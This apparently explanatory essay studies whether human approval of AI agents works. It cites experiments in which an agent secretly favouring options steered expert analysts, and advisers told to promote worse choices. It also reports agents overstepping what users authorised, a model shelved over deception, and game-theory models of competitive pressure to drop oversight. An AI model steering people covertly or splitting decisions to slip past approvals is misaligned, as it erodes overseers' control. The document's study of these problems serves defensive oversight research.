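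In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A list of dangerous commands can't solve this problem, because the same command may be fine in one session and harmful in another.

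People also have trouble recognising when they need to look harder. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents whose work could contain hidden defects. Participants ran tests and inspected the results but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found defects much more often on some than on others. A broker therefore can't rely on its manager to ask for more time whenever a contract needs it.

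### When small choices settle a large one

Even if a person makes the final decision, earlier choices may have largely settled it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts follow an AI agent when a question has more than one reasonable answer. They asked 50 professional analysts to work with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative, estimate whether an advice programme had made farms more productive, and recommend expanding or ending it.

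Before making a final recommendation, each analyst made four analytical decisions, each between two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a hidden coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. It also had instructions to switch if the data clearly supported the other option (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

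The analysts chose the agent's favoured option in 86 percent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When they later explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

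The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Favouring an option there made analysts about 17 percentage points more likely to recommend it, though this could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. If the result holds up, an actor could have people make every major decision and its AI could still determine most of them.

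The analysts may have had good reason to follow the agent. Both options were defensible and no real farm depended on the result, so they risked little by agreeing. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6 percent of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, against 55 percent of those done without it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The trial therefore shows that experts defer to AI on judgment calls, but not that they would approve a clearly bad proposal.

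An experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues suggests that people can also accept worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 participants consulted an AI adviser about imaginary purchases or personal problems. Some of the advisers were secretly instructed to promote an inferior option. This multiplied the odds that participants preferred such an option by roughly five to eight, and most still called the adviser helpful. The participants weren't professionals approving decisions in their own field, so the effect on expert reviewers could be much smaller.

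An approver may also never see the alternatives. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising an AI agent on websites focused on the path it had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised they would have chosen differently.

The freight broker faces the same risk with a two-year exclusive deal. If the AI decides which hauliers to invite, which costs to count and how to forecast demand, the manager may see one offer that is clearly better than the others. She can approve it after careful thought and still have had little influence on the outcome.

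### Making the remaining approvals count

One remedy is to reserve certain decisions for people, regardless of the software's risk estimate. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose which decisions they won't delegate. These might include starting a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the monitoring of agents. It isn't clear which decisions the companies would commit to reserving for people. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for some decisions but hasn't said which.

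A fixed list removes some of the guesswork, but an AI or an opponent can get around it by splitting a large decision into small ones. The broker can make this harder by limiting running totals, for example by requiring the manager's approval for any further contract once a haulier has received €10,000 in a month. The broker should also reserve for human approval the early choices that shape a large decision, such as which offers to compare and how to measure success. The analysts' trial had only four such choices, so reviewing them needn't take long.

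People could also form their own view before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer first. In IT之家's report on the analysts' trial, the researchers suggest asking for the user's view first, or having the agent present the strongest case for both sides. These changes may help, but the trial didn't test them, and many analysts switched even when they already had an opinion.

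Hiding the AI's arguments might work better. Auto mode's classifier receives what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic included both, the classifier performed worse on cases where an agent had overstepped. Human reviewers may need some of that information to understand an action, but they could check the facts before reading the agent's argument for it.

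People need time to judge an AI's work independently. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals using the same AI agent for a data-science assessment. Those who handed more of the work to the agent got further, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts tended to break the problem into parts and check the agent's output, so they finished less. An actor that wants its approvals to catch mistakes will have to accept a similar loss of speed on the decisions it reserves for people.

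An actor that keeps human approval at key points can test whether those approvals work by slipping in deliberately flawed proposals. American airport security does this by inserting false images of weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results only the inspectors know. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how often staff at AI companies reject flawed proposals for decisions reserved for humans. Outside testers have checked some of these companies' automatic monitors this way, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

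A reliable estimate takes many tests. If the manager rejects 12 of 20 flawed contracts, her true catch rate could be from about 39 to 78 percent. She may also be more careful if she suspects a test, which would make the result too high. But suspicion could be useful, because a reviewer who expects a bad contract every week has a reason to keep reading.

Flawed proposals can't show whether staff defer to the AI on judgment calls where both options are defensible. For those, an actor could repeat the analysts' trial on its own staff, randomly assigning which option the AI favours. If the staff tend to choose whichever option the AI was assigned, the AI is effectively making the decision.

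These remedies add reviewing time to the earlier example. If an independent review takes 30 minutes instead of ten, and the actor adds two flawed proposals to the 20 real decisions, its reviewer needs 660 minutes. If the AI can keep working during the reviews, they still fit within the 1,000 minutes the job takes anyway. But if the AI works ten times faster, the job takes only 100 minutes, and the actor needs about eight reviewers to keep up.

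## How strong is the pressure on restrained parties to follow?

Tiered review can recover much of the speed lost to human approval. Whether a restrained actor also gives up its remaining approvals depends on what it would gain by doing so, both while its rivals keep theirs and after they give them up.

### Four games

Suppose two freight brokers each make a profit of €10 million a year when both keep human approval. A broker that drops approval takes €4 million of business from a rival that keeps it, but loses €2 million to errors, exploitation and departing customers. If both drop it, neither takes business from the other, but each still loses €2 million. Each cell of the table gives the first broker's profit and then the second's, in millions of euros.

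| | Second broker keeps approval | Second broker delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First broker keeps approval | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| First broker delegates | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

Either broker earns €2 million more by delegating, whatever the other does. Both therefore delegate, and each earns €8 million instead of the €10 million each would earn if neither delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

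The losses from delegating may also depend on whether the rival delegates. A broker that delegates alone could lose more customers, because customers can move to a firm where a person answers for mistakes. If both delegate, their pricing programs might set off a price war. The next table keeps the captured business at €4 million and changes only the losses.

| Loss if one delegates alone | Loss if both delegate | Profit from delegating alone | Profit if both keep approval | Profit if both delegate | Profit from keeping approval alone | Game |
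|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 | Stag hunt |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 6 | Chicken |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 6 | No pressure |

In the stag hunt, a broker is better off delegating only if its rival delegates too, so it does best to keep approval if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to keep it. In chicken, mutual delegation is the worst outcome, so a broker whose rival has already delegated should keep approval and accept the lost business. In the last row, a broker loses money by delegating whether or not its rival does.

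Tiered review can end the prisoner's dilemma. If it cuts the business a firm loses to a fully delegating rival from €4 million to €1 million, full delegation is no longer worth the €2 million of losses it causes.

### When the game repeats

The brokers compete every year, so each can respond to what the other does. Suppose both keep approval until one notices that the other has dropped it, and then both delegate for good. Let R be a broker's yearly profit while both keep approval, T its profit while it delegates alone, and P its profit once both delegate. If it values next year's profit at δ times this year's, it does best to keep approval when:

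δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, this is (12 − 10) / (12 − 8), or 0.5. A broker that drops approval gains €2 million in the first year and loses €2 million in every later year. It should therefore keep approval if a euro next year is worth at least 50 cents to it now. Most healthy firms would value next year's euro well above 50 cents, but one that may run out of cash next month might not.

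| Situation | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| The rival notices after one year | 0.50 |
| The rival notices after two years | 0.71 |
| The edge grows fast, so delegating alone earns €20 million | 0.83 |
| The early delegator keeps part of its lead and earns €9.5 million after its rival follows | 0.80 |

In the last row, the threshold falls back to 0.5 if the rival can catch up completely. But if the early delegator still earns more than €10 million after its rival follows, as it might if its lead compounds, no δ is high enough.

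The formula shows only that restraint can last. Mutual delegation is also stable, because neither broker gains by bringing back approval alone.

### Races that risk a shared disaster

The brokers mostly bear their own losses, but a serious mistake in AI development or war could harm both sides. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

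A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. The variable e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. Keeping human approval is one way to choose a higher s.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and e = 1. The leader sets its safety at 0.3, because the other team could overtake a more cautious leader by cutting its own safety. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. If the leader were ahead by 1 or more, it could choose full safety without being overtaken. The table shows the average chance of disaster when µ = 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

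| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely here with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information about capabilities. If a team doesn't know where it stands, cutting safety only slightly improves its chance of winning, and the team runs the extra risk even if it would have won anyway. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a much stronger reason to cut safety.

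In this model the race happens once, and nobody can respond to a rival's choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed of development at any time. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed speed, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it develops at full speed, β the rate at which its rival's progress reduces that profit, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slower pace. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing course. Between these thresholds, the firms may settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety research.

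Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and safety research advances at half speed. The lower cutoff is then a 5 percent yearly risk of disaster, and the upper cutoff is 10 percent. A higher risk makes restraint easier because each firm has more to lose by racing.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 15 percent, firms that face a 7 percent risk can hold back if each learns of the other's progress within about 4.7 years. At a 5.5 percent risk, that limit falls to about one year.

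The two models disagree less about transparency than they seem to, because they consider different information. Armstrong and colleagues show that knowing how capable a rival is can be dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh show that it helps to notice when a rival stops holding back. An AI company could let outsiders check which decisions need human approval without revealing how good its unreleased models are.

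Even that kind of transparency can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can't restart once it stops and may fear that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that fear of coming second can make players race however large the shared disaster would be. This result depends heavily on how rivals respond, because the prospect of disaster gives an actor little reason to hold back if its rival will cause the disaster anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in an actor's own interest, partly on the grounds that it makes opponents more likely to race.

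### Real and believed edges

Actors respond to the advantage they expect, even if the real one is different. Suppose a broker that delegates would capture only €1 million of business, but both brokers believe it would capture €4 million. Both delegate and earn €8 million instead of €10 million, though neither had anything to fear from the other. Either could now earn €9 million by bringing back human approval, but it may never learn this if it has nothing to compare its results with.

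People can badly misjudge how AI affects their work. In METR's first study of experienced programmers, published in 2025, the programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The study compared work with and without AI, not with and without human approval, but beliefs about the effect of approval matter too. An executive who believes that removing approval would bring the fivefold gain that seems possible when agents sit idle will feel far more pressure to remove it than one who expects a gain of 25 percent.

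Fear of a rival's lead can be just as mistaken. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president partly on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a few and that the United States was ahead. The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, though the mistaken belief wasn't the only reason.

### What AI companies have done

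In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Its new policy separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). But the policy concedes that the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the commitment because of losses it expected, so the decision is better evidence that it believed it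 was under pressure than that it had actually lost anything.

Anthropic (2026) also gave a reason other than competition. It wrote that it had met its existing safety standard at reasonable cost, but that a single company might be unable to meet stricter ones. For example, protecting a model from the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies. But without rivals, Anthropic could have waited for that help.

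The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development if necessary, either when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own fall short. In June, Anthropic also called for a pause, on condition that leading AI companies in several countries stopped too. These positions fit a stag hunt, in which an actor is willing to hold back if others do.

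A stag hunt depends on trust, which the policy change may have reduced. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless.

OpenAI has held back several times in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. It paused some training after the July attack on Hugging Face, and in August it restricted work on Astra. Other models then took up about 85 percent of the computing power freed by the Astra restriction, which OpenAI thinks happened because researchers found other uses for the chips. Its figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

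By that measure, the restrictions put OpenAI at very little disadvantage, but they did little to slow its research as a whole. A rival that wanted reassurance about OpenAI's overall pace would have learned little from a limit on one model.

Idle chips are only part of the cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" from stronger security, and in mid-August the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. A company that delegated everything to AI would need such monitoring at least as much, so the extra computing isn't a cost of keeping human approval.

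In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A leading company can evidently withstand a delay of about a month, but this is weak evidence about whether it could withstand a delay of a year. Shelving the model may also have made commercial sense, since tests reportedly found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

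Company leaders increasingly say they want to slow down. Within nine hours on September 12, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he also thought the need to build defences was the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

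Such statements are easy to make, and some observers don't believe them. When Anthropic proposed a slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of one, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. OpenAI's delays since then show that a company can slow some of its work by itself, but they don't show that several companies would do so together for long.

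### Would leaders compete until they lost control?

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, doubts that competition would push leaders into losing control to AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that only a few dozen people control the dominant states and AI companies. If AI does what its owners intend, these people will have honest and very capable AI advisers to warn them before that happens. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them reach agreements.

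He also considers that this could fail if there are twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries instead of a handful of actors. If each actor independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90 percent with two actors but only about 36 percent with twenty.

Checking compliance could also be difficult. One country's AI might need to inspect another country's training data and code before relying on that country's AI to keep a promise. The second country might refuse, because the inspector could pass its secrets to a rival.

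Some of those who replied to Davidson had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. One of them noted that there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation, so the parties may fail to agree even if a deal would help everyone. Leaders might also knowingly accept wealth and power for the next hundred years in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Another commenter asked why good advice from AI would save leaders who so often choose bad advisers today.

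Another reply questioned how much power the people in charge really have. British tax officials still collect money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. A different commenter objected that kings lost their power only through executions, revolutions and the threat of more.

Davidson's objection seems strongest when there are few actors, they can see what the others are doing, and the danger is obvious. It is weaker when leaders give up control through many small decisions, none of which looks dangerous enough for an adviser to insist on stopping. The objection also concerns the final loss of control, and leaders could drop most of their approvals under competitive pressure and still stop well short of that.

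### Threats instead of imitation

A restrained actor can respond to a delegating rival without copying it. A broker might advertise that a person is responsible for every large contract, or lobby for a law that requires human approval. In the prisoner's dilemma above, expected fines of more than €2 million a year would remove the reason to delegate. States usually can't fine each other, but they can threaten force.

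Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects if the rival seemed close to dominance. The sabotage could range from covert hacking of training runs to missile strikes on data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Suppose the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma describe two states, and successful sabotage cuts the payoff for being the only one to delegate from 12 to 4. A state then does better by keeping human approval, which is worth 10, if the chance of successful sabotage is above 25 percent.

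Its rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. If the rival does nothing, its payoff is 6. If sabotage would restore that to 10 but retaliation would then reduce it by more than 4, the rival should accept being behind. If being behind meant permanent domination, with a payoff of 0, it would risk retaliation that reduced its payoff by up to 10. Threats of sabotage are therefore more believable against a decisive advantage than against a small one.

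Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND questioned whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, but a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded, and nobody has agreed at what point. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states may not be able to tell how close their rivals are. A state could also spread its models across hidden sites, so that an attack would delay it only briefly.

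Full delegation would be even harder to deter than a large AI project. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether an officer approves the AI's decisions, and a state could drop its approval rules within the first minutes of a crisis. The threat of sabotage could also encourage delegation, because a state that expects a fast cyberattack on its data centres has a strong reason to let AI defend them without waiting for human approval.
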